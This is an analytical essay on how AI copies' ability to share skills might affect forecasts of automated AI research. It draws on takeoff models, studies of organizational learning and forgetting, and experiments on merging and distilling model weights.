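Forecasting models do include some of the advantages of being copyable. Davidson and Houlden's 30 replacements for each researcher are equally capable from the first day. None of them needs years of education, and the company doesn't have to find more talented people to expand. When software improves, the equation also raises the productivity of the whole AI workforce immediately, so any improvement that makes it into the software is in effect shared without delay. This is faster than real systems allow, because they need time for training and testing.

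Davidson and Houlden also allow for better coordination when they estimate how far software can improve. They guess that exchanging internal activations instead of words could make large teams 3 to 10 times as capable. This is one of many possible gains over human learning that they list, along with better data and better learning algorithms. In total, they think software could improve by a factor of a million to 10 quadrillion before reaching its limit.

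This allowance raises the ceiling on progress but has almost no effect on the pace at the start. The effective computing power behind AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a factor of 3 to 10 equals six months to a year of extra progress at recent rates. That gain would come sometime before the end of a process with room for 6 to 16 years of such progress. Experiments on passing activations between copies have so far shown little advantage over text on ordinary problems, so they give no reason for a larger allowance.

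Davidson and Houlden define software to include data and fine-tuning. If a developer trains the next model on the collected experience of a million copies, S already includes the resulting progress, and a forecaster who added a separate bonus for it could count it twice. However, the estimate of r comes from a period when people did the research and image-recognition systems learned almost nothing from being used. If learning from deployed copies becomes a large new source of improvement, a rate based on that history will be too low.

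Takeoff models do include some sharing, since they assume that copies start out equal and that improvements reach all of them at once. But they include nothing that would make the penalty for working in parallel smaller for AI copies than for people. One AI Futures Model author has agreed that the model should ideally have different penalties for the two. The models also leave out the possibility that copies become better researchers because more of them are gathering experience.

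### Research taste and accumulated experience

The second gap is easiest to see in the AI Futures Model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes. The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, it catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, which means skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself.

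The model multiplies research taste by the rate at which a company can run experiments. That rate depends on both coding labor and computing power, and the λ of 0.5 applies only to coding labor. Once coding labor is plentiful, computing power becomes the bottleneck and each added coder makes less difference. Raising λ would therefore do less in this model than in Davidson and Houlden's. Better taste avoids this bottleneck, because a researcher who picks better experiments gets more from the same computing power.

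For this reason the developers pay special attention to what they call a taste-only singularity, in which each doubling of AI's contribution to research comes faster than the last even though only taste improves. This happens if improvements in taste outpace the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the developers, it occurred in 38% of simulations. In the median simulation, each doubling took 20% longer than the last.

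Small differences in how fast taste grows can change this result a lot. *TasteVal* (2026) compared the experimental taste of AI systems with that of human experts and related it to a general index of AI capability. Taste doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, whereas the settings of another developer, Daniel Kokotajlo, implied a doubling about every 8 points. Using the faster rate in the model raised the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%. The calculation assumes that the recent rate will continue, and it also relies on an assumption about the parts of research taste that the test didn't measure.

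*TasteVal*'s result shows that sharing could matter most for research taste, although the paper did not test sharing. People seem to develop taste largely by seeing how experiments turn out, and one person can follow only a limited number in a career. A developer could train a model on the plans and results of every experiment that its copies run. After training on tens of thousands of experiments, the model could skip new ones whose results it can already predict. If this made taste improve faster, the effect would build up over time, unlike the one-time saving from less duplication.

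In the AI Futures Model, taste rises with an AI's effective computing power, not with the number of experiments its copies have seen. To represent pooled experience, a modeler would have to raise the assumed growth rate of taste or add a variable for shared experience that grows with the number of copies at work and makes each copy more productive.

That stock would have diminishing returns of its own, since many of the copies' records would be nearly identical. Old experience may also lose value as research moves on, because knowing which training methods worked for last year's models helps less if this year's have a different design. Faster progress would then make a company's stock lose value faster. If useful experience grows only in proportion to the software itself, the new term might make little difference.

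Kokotajlo considers pooled learning when he discusses the model's results, although it isn't one of the model's variables. He thinks that current AI's slow learning from data might not prevent the automation of research, because AI could learn from "the whole fleet of deployed agents". He also suggests that frequent weight updates might make up for the lack of continual learning. In this account, sharing compensates for a weakness that might otherwise delay takeoff. A forecaster who already assumes that AI will match human researchers shouldn't add the full benefit of sharing on top, because AI may need some of that benefit to reach that level.

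### A ceiling on how many researchers can work at once

A constant λ oddly implies that there is no limit to how much adding researchers can speed up research. With a λ of 0.6, a million times as many researchers do about 4,000 times as much effective research, and another million-fold increase multiplies that by about 4,000 again. With enough researchers, software could double in an afternoon or even in a second.

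The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory that wants to produce its robots more quickly or cheaply. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests at the same time. Trammell calls tools and methods of this kind parallelization technology, and replaces the unlimited supply of useful researchers with a cap:

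effective research = the smaller of (research inputs, what parallelization technology can support)

He cites Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many AI agents, as an example of such technology. He thinks the tools for working together have historically improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter constraint. Automation could make researchers abundant so quickly that the tools become the tighter constraint instead.

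In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is still necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient, because the outcome also depends on how fast the parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the supply of research inputs, the cap never matters and the standard forecast holds. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate but won't make it keep rising.

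Trammell expects AI copies to be easier to coordinate than people because they start out alike and can exchange code and experiment logs. He thinks this could cause a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

The jump might happen only once. Suppose a company has a million AI researchers, but its tools allow only 10,000 to work usefully at once. If better sharing raises that number to 100,000, effective research rises tenfold. If the company then improves its software and runs two million researchers, effective research stays the same because the tools still support only 100,000. To accelerate further, the company has to keep raising the cap, which is itself a research problem. Switching from people to copies removes years of education and months of introduction to a project, but only once. Similarly, if the company has already cut the time to share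 a result from a month to a minute, removing that last minute saves very little time.

In Davidson and Houlden's equation, a jump of this kind would multiply the constant at the front and leave λ and r unchanged. They note that doubling the initial speed makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast and doubles its maximum pace. That would make a big difference to people living through it, but it wouldn't turn a process that slows down into one that speeds up, as an increase in r could.

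Further improvements might follow the jump. Besides passing on results quickly, a million researchers have to divide the work, choose promising directions and combine what they find, and AI systems might keep getting better at all of this as they become more capable. Methods for sharing skills could also improve for a long time, for instance if researchers learned to merge separately trained copies without damaging their skills. It is unclear whether these improvements would keep pace with the growing number of researchers. Trammell says that this has "barely been studied", and he suggests testing it by giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents.

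Large groups also need variety. Trammell points out that copies of a current model have highly correlated biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually use fine-tuning and continual learning to make AI teams more varied than human ones, which would mean that not all copies have the same weights.

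Trammell does not claim that the cap will prevent or even delay an explosion. He also lists ways automation could speed up research without adding researchers. Each copy could become more intelligent, and AI researchers presumably wouldn't leave to found competing companies, as human ones do.

### Why some experiments have to wait

Even copies that shared everything instantly would have to wait for the results of experiments. A project might need five rounds of experiments, each taking a week to run and another week for the researchers to study the results and plan what to do next. That project would take ten weeks. If the researchers thought much faster and shared everything at once, the weeks of study would shrink to almost nothing, but the experiments would still take five weeks. The project would finish at most twice as fast, however many copies the company had.

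The company could try to save time by running later rounds before it knows the results of earlier ones. With five rounds of ten options each, working in sequence takes 50 experiments, while trying every possible sequence of choices at once takes 100,000. Trammell gives the more extreme example of replacing research with a test of every possible setting of a model's weights. A model with 10 trillion weights has more possible settings than anyone could store. Researchers with good taste can guess which results are likely, so they need to prepare for only a few.

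Some steps within a single experiment must also happen in order, because each training update starts from the weights the last one produced. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side and, up to a point, make each update faster. But Trammell argues that only technological advances, such as faster chips, can shorten a chain of dependent steps. In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the longer paper behind his article, he suggests using past improvements to a small language model to see how much of this research had to happen in sequence. Separate teams could have found two improvements at the same time if they work independently of each other, but researchers probably had to find them in order if one helps only in combination with the other.

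Limited computing power is a separate constraint, though people often confuse it with this one. If a company has 30 times as many researchers and the same chips, each researcher gets a thirtieth as much computing power for experiments. This is why α is below 1 in Davidson and Houlden's equation. They assume that labor can keep making up for scarce computing power at the same rate, however much labor there is, and they acknowledge that this assumption is important. If labor is harder to substitute for computing power than they assume, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing. The AI Futures Model's developers are very unsure about this, and their 90% range for how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research is 2 to 201 times.

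Sharing helps more when research is limited by scarce computing power than when it is limited by a long sequence of steps. If a thousand copies can see every result, none has to repeat an experiment that another has run, and the chips are free for something new. Some evidence suggests that researchers can adapt to having less computing power. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews for AI 2027 in which researchers thought they would work only 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. But those researchers were imagining a cut from today's levels, and a company with millions of AI researchers would be much further from anything they had experienced.

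Ord shows that the time taken by sequential steps also limits how explosive growth can be. He defines generation time as the length of one cycle in which AI improves the AI that does the next round of research. In models like Davidson and Houlden's, if there is no ceiling, growth that stays faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord finds that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks toward zero. If every cycle takes at least some fixed time, each can still bring a bigger improvement than the last, and growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date.

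The sharing delay is part of the generation time whenever the next round of research depends on what the copies learned in the last one. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which some of the software gains had to go toward shortening training runs as progress sped up. The chance of making three years of progress in one year stayed between 56% and 57%. That result depends on developers being able to keep shortening training runs.

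## How quickly skills spread in human organizations

Calling AI skill sharing fast implies a comparison with people, who pass on skills at very different speeds. New workers at one car plant matched experienced ones after watching them for a week, while researchers usually study for many years before they discover anything. The speed depends largely on where an organization keeps its skills. Newcomers benefit from a better tool or procedure on their first day, but they have to learn anything that only their colleagues know.

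Economists describe improvement through practice with a learning curve:

labor or defects per unit = A × E^(−b)

A is a constant, E is experience (usually the number of units built so far), and b sets how quickly the inputs needed per unit fall as experience grows. Wright observed in 1936 that inputs per plane fell by about 20% with each doubling of the number of aircraft built, which corresponds to a b of 0.32. The curve shows that an organization has learned, but not whether the knowledge is in its workers, its managers or its equipment.

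### A second shift that started ahead of the first

In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) tracked nearly 200,000 cars through several hundred operations at an assembly plant, in a year when the automaker had just redesigned both the car and how the plant built it. The early cars averaged about 70 defects each. The average fell to about 20 after eight weeks and about 10 by the end of the year. Defects per car roughly halved with each tenfold increase in the number of cars built.

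Seven weeks after the first shift began, the plant added a second shift of new workers, who had spent the previous week watching the first. The newcomers had slightly fewer defects than the first shift from the start, and 5–10% fewer on average over the year. They should have started with far more if the skill had been mainly in people's heads. Syverson told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that the newcomers probably had less experience on average, because senior workers mostly chose the first shift. Levitt and colleagues describe their result as similar to that of Epple, Argote and Murphy (1996), who had already studied a plant that added a second shift in *An empirical investigation of the microstructure of knowledge acquisition and transfer*.

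The plant had a routine for turning what workers learned into changes on the line. Each team looked after five consecutive operations and wrote any problems on a whiteboard. About every two weeks, managers met with the team to decide what to change, such as the tool layout or the order of the steps. When the plant added a second shift, the line already included seven weeks of these changes.

Other patterns in the data fit this account. The stations that caused the most trouble on one shift tended to cause the most on the other, although different people worked there. Levitt and colleagues calculated that keeping absences at the level of the plant's better days would have lowered defects by only about 1%. In the version published in 2013, Levitt, List and Syverson concluded that workers were an important channel for the plant's knowledge but did not retain most of it. They couldn't entirely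 rule out that the newcomers learned everything during their week of watching, but that wouldn't explain why the newcomers did better than the people they had watched.

The newcomers had an easy case, since they built the same car on the same line. When the plant introduced a second model on the same platform, its defect rate started high and took four weeks to fall to the first model's. A third model never caught up that year, and in the last twelve weeks it still had about 16 defects per car, compared with 8 for the other two. So the plant could pass its lessons to new people quickly but could apply only some of them to a new product. Researchers are more often in the position of the plant with a new model, because each discovery changes what they work on next.

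The car plant sets a faster human baseline than one might expect. A working week is about 40 hours, and it can easily take a developer eight hours to train a new skill into a model's weights. Human organizations also copy some of what they know through software. A newly hired engineer can run all of a company's software on the first day without understanding how it was written, so having the same software gives a new AI copy no advantage. Copying weights adds most for skills that people haven't managed to turn into a tool or a procedure.

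### What organizations forget

Some of the best-known evidence that organizations lose skills comes from the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships in large numbers during World War II. According to a University of Houston course page, each yard's first ships took more than six months to build, and by late 1943 a ship took thirty days. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that knowledge gained through production faded rapidly, so a yard's total output to date overstated the knowledge it still had.

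In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) found similar losses in a much simpler business, pizza stores. They collected a year and a half of weekly data from 36 stores in Pennsylvania with ten different owners. Costs per unit fell significantly as the stores gained experience, but the knowledge behind these savings faded rapidly.

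Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, put a number on the loss for an aircraft, Lockheed's L-1011. The company built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984. By the 112th plane, the labor needed had fallen to about a sixth of what the first had taken. Then it started to rise, which an ordinary learning curve can't explain. Benkard allowed experience to fade:

experience this month = 0.96 × last month's experience + planes built last month

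With this change, the model fit both the fall in labor and the later rise. At a factor of 0.96 a month, 61% of a company's experience survives a year. Benkard also found that only about 70% of the tasks carried over between two versions of the plane, even though the same plants built both.

Conditions at Lockheed made it especially easy to lose skills. Output varied from 4 to 42 planes a year, and workers it laid off in a slump often weren't available when orders recovered. Under the union contract, senior employees could move into better jobs as they opened up, so one vacancy could lead to as many as ten changes of position. Industry executives told Benkard that even a change meant to improve efficiency could set production back by disrupting workers' routines, so companies kept the same methods for as long as they could.

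Later studies with more detailed data found less forgetting. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson 2007) used records from the National Archives and found much lower rates for the shipyards. For aircraft, *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes a study by Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two of whom had worked on costs at Lockheed's competitor McDonnell Douglas. The researchers accounted for strikes, parts shortages and airlines' demands for parts from unfinished planes. These disruptions explained the rising costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 without organizational forgetting. For Lockheed, they had no data on parts shortages and used a substitute, but forgetting again mattered much less. Benkard had tried strikes as an explanation without success, so the shortages may explain the different result. The true loss at Lockheed was probably well below 39% a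 year.

The learning itself may also have been smaller than it looked. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, linked much of the rise in output per worker at one large yard to more equipment per worker and to lower quality, as more of the ships developed serious fractures that endangered their crews.

AI copies have an advantage in retaining skills, though the later studies suggest it is smaller than the early ones implied. A developer can store a model's weights indefinitely, whereas a company can lose skills when employees leave. But further training can overwrite a model's old skills, and stored knowledge can become less relevant. Lockheed's experience with one version of its plane would have been only partly useful for the next even if no employees had left.

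### Why good practice stays where it is

Gabriel Szulanski, a management researcher, frequently found that one unit of a large company performed twice as well as a comparable one, and sometimes ten times as well. To find out why the better method doesn't spread, Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, studied 122 attempts to transfer 38 practices within eight companies, including Chevron and Rank Xerox. The practices ranged from software development procedures to cost accounting methods, and all of them required many people to work together. For each transfer, Szulanski sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit adopting it and a third party.

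Managers usually blame motivation. They think that one unit guards its secrets and the other resents ideas from outside. Szulanski's statistical analysis gave the most weight to three other barriers:

| Barrier to transfer | Weight |
|---|---|
| The receiving unit knew too little to make use of the practice | 0.53 |
| Nobody fully understood why the practice worked | 0.34 |
| The two units had a distant or difficult relationship | 0.33 |
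| The receiving unit lacked motivation | 0.18 |
| The source unit lacked motivation | 0.05 |

The survey can't prove what caused the difficulties. It relied on participants' impressions, it missed many failed attempts, and Szulanski had asked the companies to favor transfers that had been hard. The sample was also large enough to give reliable weights only for the three largest barriers. Still, the result makes sense for practices that involve many people, because even an eager recipient can't adopt something it doesn't understand.

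These transfers took far longer than the week it took at the car plant. Szulanski notes from earlier research that deciding whether to attempt a transfer often takes months. The receiving unit then has to adapt the practice and solve unexpected problems. Szulanski's respondents still reported difficulties four to eight months after the receiving units started using the new methods.

Copies of one AI model would avoid much of this. They have the same background knowledge, so a note that makes sense to one copy will usually make sense to another, and they have no history of bad relations. If the developer copies the weights, a skill also transfers even when nobody understands why it works. Not knowing why is still a problem when a copy has to write the lesson down or use it in a different setting. If a copy has learned that a training method works but not why, the others can't tell whether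 it will still work on a larger model.

### The years before a first discovery

In science, much of the delay comes before a person joins a research team. The more a field has discovered, the longer a newcomer has to study to reach its frontier, a problem the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones used data on Nobel Prize winners and great inventors to measure how their ages changed over the 20th century. The age at which they made their noted innovations rose by about six years, and the age at which they began producing major ideas rose by about eight.

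An aging workforce could produce the same trend in average age, so Jones tested for this separately and found considerable support for a real fall in what young innovators achieve. A later summary of the work, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011), adds that innovators don't make up for the late start by getting more done after early middle age. The summary also links the pattern to the age at which people finish their doctorates. The evidence covers only exceptional people, and doctorates can take longer for reasons other than a growing body of knowledge.

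The burden of learning existing knowledge doesn't grow as fast as knowledge does, because people find simpler ways to teach what they know. CAI's *Burden of Knowledge Demands New Kind of Innovator* (2015) points out that children now learn in elementary school that the Earth orbits the Sun, an idea that got Galileo into trouble with the Inquisition. But reaching the frontier still takes years of study, and researchers have to specialize, which makes them more dependent on colleagues in other specialties.

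Copying has its clearest advantage over human practice in education. A university has to educate every new researcher separately, and the thousandth takes as long as the first, whereas a developer pays to train a model once, however many copies it runs. A model trained on many fields may also need less help from specialists, which would reduce communication somewhat. But models of AI takeoff already include the saving on education.

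### Training, communication and duplicated work

Forecasters mostly set the parallelization exponent λ between 0.4 and 0.7. These values combine several sources of lost time, including training newcomers, communicating with colleagues, and duplicating work, and copying affects each of these differently.

The burden of training newcomers depends more on how fast a team grows than on how large it is, and it can be temporary. During the three weeks when the car plant's second shift was getting up to speed, the first shift had about 15% more defects than Levitt and colleagues would otherwise have expected, perhaps because managers were busy with the newcomers. After that, the second shift built as many cars as the first, so the plant had roughly doubled its output by doubling its workforce. A field that keeps growing quickly, as AI research has, always has newcomers to train. Someone who compared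 the field's output with its headcount could mistake the effect of this training for a permanent disadvantage of size.

Copying an AI avoids nearly all of the time it takes to train a newcomer. A new copy still has to read about the project it is joining, but it doesn't need an experienced colleague to stop work and teach it.

Communication takes up more of each person's time in a larger team, even if nobody new ever joins. Suppose each member of a team spends 1% of the working week keeping up with each colleague. In a team of 11, everyone spends a tenth of the week on this, and the team does the work of about 10 people. In a team of 51, everyone spends half the week on it, and the team does the work of about 25. A team of 101 would get nothing done. Companies avoid this by dividing people into groups and having managers pass on summaries, which saves time but loses detail.

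AI copies can read and write much faster than people, which would raise the limit on group size but not remove it. If keeping up with each colleague took 0.01% of a copy's time rather than 1%, communication would use up half of everyone's time at 5,001 copies instead of 51. Training the copies' findings into shared weights could spare them much of the reading, but they would still have to decide what each of them should do next.

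Duplicated work is a problem that the car plant hardly had, because a second identical car is worth as much as the first, while a second identical discovery adds little. If a field has 100 equally promising ideas and each researcher tests one at random without knowing the others' choices, 100 researchers would test about 63 of the ideas and 200 would test about 87. Doubling the number of researchers therefore raises output by 37%, which gives a λ of 0.45. That is within the range forecasters use, even though the example includes no time spent on training or communication. With only 10 researchers, duplication would be rare, and doubling their number would give a λ of 0.93.

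Copying doesn't prevent duplicated work and could make it worse, since copies with the same weights are likely to favor the same ideas. If several copies run the same experiment at the same time, sharing the results afterwards can't recover the lost time. To avoid this, the copies have to share their plans before they start, for instance by claiming ideas on a common list. This takes much less communication than telling everyone everything.

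How much AI could raise λ therefore depends on which of these factors accounts for most of the human penalty. If it is training, copies start with a large advantage before they share anything they have learned on the job, but if it is duplication, they may have no advantage until someone divides up the work. Factory studies can't settle this because they measure how production improves with experience, while λ describes how discovery changes with the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden use a single exponent for the whole penalty, so their value of 0.6 doesn't show how much of the penalty would disappear if the researchers were copies.

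## Experiments on sharing skills through model weights

Copies of a model start with the same skills, but what they learn afterwards is harder to combine. If one copy trains on mathematics and another on programming, copying the first one's weights onto the second would erase the second's programming training. Researchers have tested several ways to build a single model with both skills. The best methods keep nearly everything that a handful of specialists learned. The methods that need the least compute only do arithmetic on the weights. They sometimes work almost as well, but they can also ruin the model.

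### Averaging and adding weight changes

The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights. *Model soups* (2022) did this with models from several fine-tuning runs. A developer would normally keep only the best of these models, but the averaged model was often better and took no more compute to run.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combined different skills. They described each skill by its task vector, the list of changes that fine-tuning made to the weights:

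task vector = fine-tuned weights − original weights

They then added the task vectors to the original model:

merged weights = original weights + s × (sum of the task vectors)

The scaling factor s sets how strongly the changes apply, and the developer chooses it by testing several values. With two skills, setting s to ½ is the same as averaging the two fine-tuned models.

Merging works best if the skills change different weights, or change the same weights in the same direction. Otherwise the skills interfere with each other. Suppose a model has only three weights. Learning skill A changes them by 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, and learning skill B changes them by −0.3, −0.2 and 0.

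| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change for skill A | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Change for skill B | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Averaging | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| Adding (s = 1) | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| TIES | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

Averaging nearly cancels the change to weight 1, because the two skills change it in opposite directions. If both skills depend on that weight, the merged model may be bad at both. Averaging keeps the full change to weight 2 but halves the change that skill A needs in weight 3, even though skill B doesn't use that weight. Adding the task vectors keeps the full change to weight 3 but moves weight 2 twice as far as either skill requires.

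*TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced a method that aims to resolve such conflicts. It trims each task vector by setting the smallest changes to zero. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example, trimming removes skill A's change of 0.1. For weight 1, the positive total of 0.4 is larger than the negative total of 0.3, so skill A keeps its whole change and skill B loses its own. TIES treats small changes as noise. If the 0.1 mattered to skill A, trimming has removed a useful change that skill B would not have interfered with.

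*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) measures interference as the average of the squared changes minus the square of the average change. For weight 1 this is 0.125 − 0.0025 = 0.1225, so averaging removes 98% of the average squared change. Averaging removes half of it at weight 3 and none at weight 2. The paper distinguishes clashes like the one at weight 1 from one-sided changes like the one at weight 3, which may hold knowledge that only one specialist has.

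### How much of each skill survives a merge

Ilharco and colleagues merged image-recognition models that had each learned one of eight tasks, such as reading traffic signs or sorting satellite photos. Merged models with two skills kept 98.9% of the single-task models' accuracy on average, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2%. *Model Merging* (2026) reports 96.98% for a newer method on the same eight tasks, using a larger image model.

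These percentages overstate how well merging works, because the original model could already do part of each task. The larger image model averaged 64.8% accuracy before fine-tuning and 94.0% after. A merged model with 96.98% of the specialists' accuracy therefore keeps only about 90% of the accuracy that fine-tuning added.

The two measures can differ far more than this. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six specialists from one language model with 35 billion weights, in fields such as general reasoning, following instructions and business tasks. The starting model averaged 70.1 points, and the specialists averaged 73.7 in their own fields. Merging the specialists with TIES produced a model that scored 71.6, which is 97% of the specialists' score but only 42% of their gain over the starting model. The share of the gain is the better measure of skill sharing,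 because every copy already has the starting model's skills.

Some of the loss comes from dilution, as at weight 3 in the example. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged three agents trained by reinforcement learning from the same model with 7 billion weights. One had learned coding, one tool use and one memory for long texts. The coding agent had changed only 3.2% of the weights, while each of the others had changed about half. Nearly half of the weights the memory agent had changed were ones the other two had not. Averaging the three models shrinks such changes to a third of their size. When the researchers shrank only these changes by that amount, the agent's performance in its own field dropped sharply.

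Their solution is to average changes only where they overlap and keep the others at full strength or slightly more. Judging by their scores on twelve tests, adding task vectors kept about 61% of the specialists' gain and TIES kept about 72%. The new method kept 102% to 113%, depending on one setting, so the merged agent was slightly better on average than the three specialists in their own fields. Some of this advantage may be luck. The merged agent beat the specialist by 12.5 points on one tool-use test, but scores on that test move in steps of about 4 points, which implies that it has 24 questions and the merged agent got three more right.

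Merging can also destroy abilities that both models have. Lee and colleagues merged a math specialist and a coding specialist that scored 84.4% and 81.8% on GSM8K, a test of school math problems. The merged model scored 22.0%. They raised its score to 81.4% by shrinking the averaged changes and removing those that were small compared with the interference. But on a harder math test, the repaired model scored 30.2%, below both the math specialist (53.6%) and the coding specialist (41.4%).

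Developers can often predict a collapse before merging. Lee and colleagues correctly predicted the outcomes of twelve out of fourteen merges from the weights alone, using statistics that take about two minutes to compute on an ordinary processor. The frequency with which specialists disagreed about the direction of a change, which is the conflict TIES is designed to resolve, was a misleading predictor of which merges would fail.

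Interference may be worse in some parts of a network than in others. *MergeVLA* (2025) merged four robot-control models gradually, starting with the layers closest to the input. With the first 8 of the language model's 32 blocks merged, the robot still succeeded in about 80% of trials. With more than 21 merged, it failed every time. Average scores can hide such damage if only one skill suffers. *ResMerge* (2026) therefore also reports how much of each specialist's performance the merged model retains in the worst case, and raised that figure from 83.2% to 91.6% on a model with 7 billion weights.

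Working copies would probably learn overlapping and sometimes conflicting things, unlike specialists trained for separate tasks. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) came closer to this situation in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* by merging fine-tuned models that other people had published. They collected twelve for each of four base models and ran sixteen tests. Adding task vectors was the only method that reliably beat both the base model and the individual fine-tuned models, usually by less than 1%. More sophisticated methods, including TIES, mostly didn't help.

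### Larger models and more specialists

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), Yadav, Vu and colleagues merged two to eight specialists based on Google's PaLM-2 models, which had 1 to 64 billion weights. Merges of larger models kept more of the specialists' performance and could include more specialists. At the largest sizes, the choice of merging method made little difference. Merging eight large specialists often gave better results on unfamiliar tasks than training one model on all eight tasks together.

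Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, turned such observations into a formula. They tested 10,866 merged models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and specialists in nine fields of math, science and coding:

loss = floor(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

Loss measures how badly the merged model predicts new text. N is the size of the model, k is the number of specialists, and b is a small constant. If b is zero, going from one specialist to two removes half of the loss above the floor, while going from five to six removes only a thirtieth of the original amount. In the experiments, six specialists gave over 90% of the improvement from nine.

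With all nine specialists merged, the loss was 0.739 for the smallest model and 0.430 for one with 32 billion weights. But larger models predict text better even without merging, so Yadav and colleagues' comparison of merged models with specialists of the same size is better evidence that large models are easier to merge.

The floor in this formula is the loss that the specialists' average change alone would give, so it does not represent their combined knowledge. In the derivation by Wang and colleagues, merging more specialists preserves the average change and cancels the changes specific to each one, much as a larger batch does when copies share their training updates.

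This would be a problem for a developer with a thousand copies. Suppose they all learn a common lesson that changes one weight by −0.2, and one copy also learns about a rare software fault, which changes another weight by 0.1. Averaging preserves the common lesson but shrinks the change from the rare one to 0.0001. Adding the task vectors at full strength preserves the rare lesson but changes the common lesson's weight by −200, which would surely break the model. Plain averaging therefore loses the rare lessons that make a large number of copies most useful. Yuan and colleagues' selective method might keep these lessons, but they warn that weight changes will conflict more often as the number of agents grows.

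### Merging before the copies drift apart

Specialized copies of a model become harder to merge as they train. Lee and colleagues trained one copy on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. Their estimate of how much merging would disturb the model grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training, so four times as much training roughly doubled it. Further training at a higher learning rate improved each copy in its own field but turned the merge from harmless to destructive.

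*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found a similar trade-off when averaging specialists with 4 billion weights. The merged model scored 64.8% on math when the specialists had trained for a quarter of the reference time and 20.3% when they had trained for five times the reference time. Smaller models deteriorated faster.

A developer can limit this drift by merging often, as federated learning does across many devices, such as phones. As Soltoggio and colleagues explain, each device trains on its own data and sends only its weight updates to a central server, so the data can stay private. In each round of federated averaging, the server sends every device the same weights, each device trains for a while, and the server averages the results. If the devices have very different data, the shared model can forget what it learned from some of them.

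DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses a similar method to train language models on groups of chips with slow connections between them. Each group trains alone for about 500 steps. The groups then average their total weight changes, apply the result and continue from the same weights. With eight groups, the model performed about as well as one trained by the usual method of exchanging updates at every step, although the groups communicated 500 times less.

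These results show that copies don't need constant contact to train one model together. They are weaker evidence about combining different skills, because the groups in DiLoCo learn from parts of the same general dataset. Frequent merging also gives copies less time to specialize, so they mostly contribute to a single training run, where adding copies helps little once the batch exceeds its critical size.

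### Distilling several specialists into one model

Distillation avoids arithmetic on the weights by having the specialists teach another model. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, first trained a model on a broad range of tasks. From it they made three specialists, in math, following instructions and software engineering, by reinforcement learning. The starting model then became the student. It received tasks from all three fields and wrote its own answers. For every token of an answer, the specialist in that field calculated how likely it would have been to write each possible next token. Training then reduced the mismatch between the two:

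mismatch = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to a token, and q is the probability the specialist assigns to it. If the student assigns 60% and 40% to two possible tokens and the specialist assigns them 20% and 80%, the mismatch is about 0.38. It is zero when their probabilities are the same.

This resembles the counterfactual teaching that Ortega and colleagues proposed. The student gets help with its own mistakes, which might never appear in a specialist's answers. It also gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives a single score for a whole attempt. In instruction following, the student came close to the specialist after about 25,000 attempts, a seventh of the roughly 175,000 used to train the specialist. In software engineering, it needed about 30,000 attempts, a fifth of the specialist's 150,000 or so.

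The student kept 94% of the specialists' gain, compared with 88% for a model that practiced all three fields together. With the same method, a model with 309 billion weights matched or beat its specialists on five of seven tests. Several companies now use the method for released models, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists into one model.

Liang and colleagues found that distillation is less reliable when the specialists have drifted far from the student. With their six specialists, the basic method kept only 30% of the gain, less than TIES, and the student got worse at one kind of business task. They raised this to 97% by starting from the average of all the models, choosing tasks that a specialist could do and the student couldn't, and giving every specialist equal influence regardless of the length of its answers. Starting from the original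 student instead of the average lowered the result by 20 percentage points.

The 97% figure is somewhat misleading in its precision, because the specialists scored only 3.6 points higher than the starting model. The last stage of training raised the share from 91% to 97%, but it raised the average score by just 0.2 points. A replication with public models and five fields gave a similar 97.5%, which makes the overall result more convincing.

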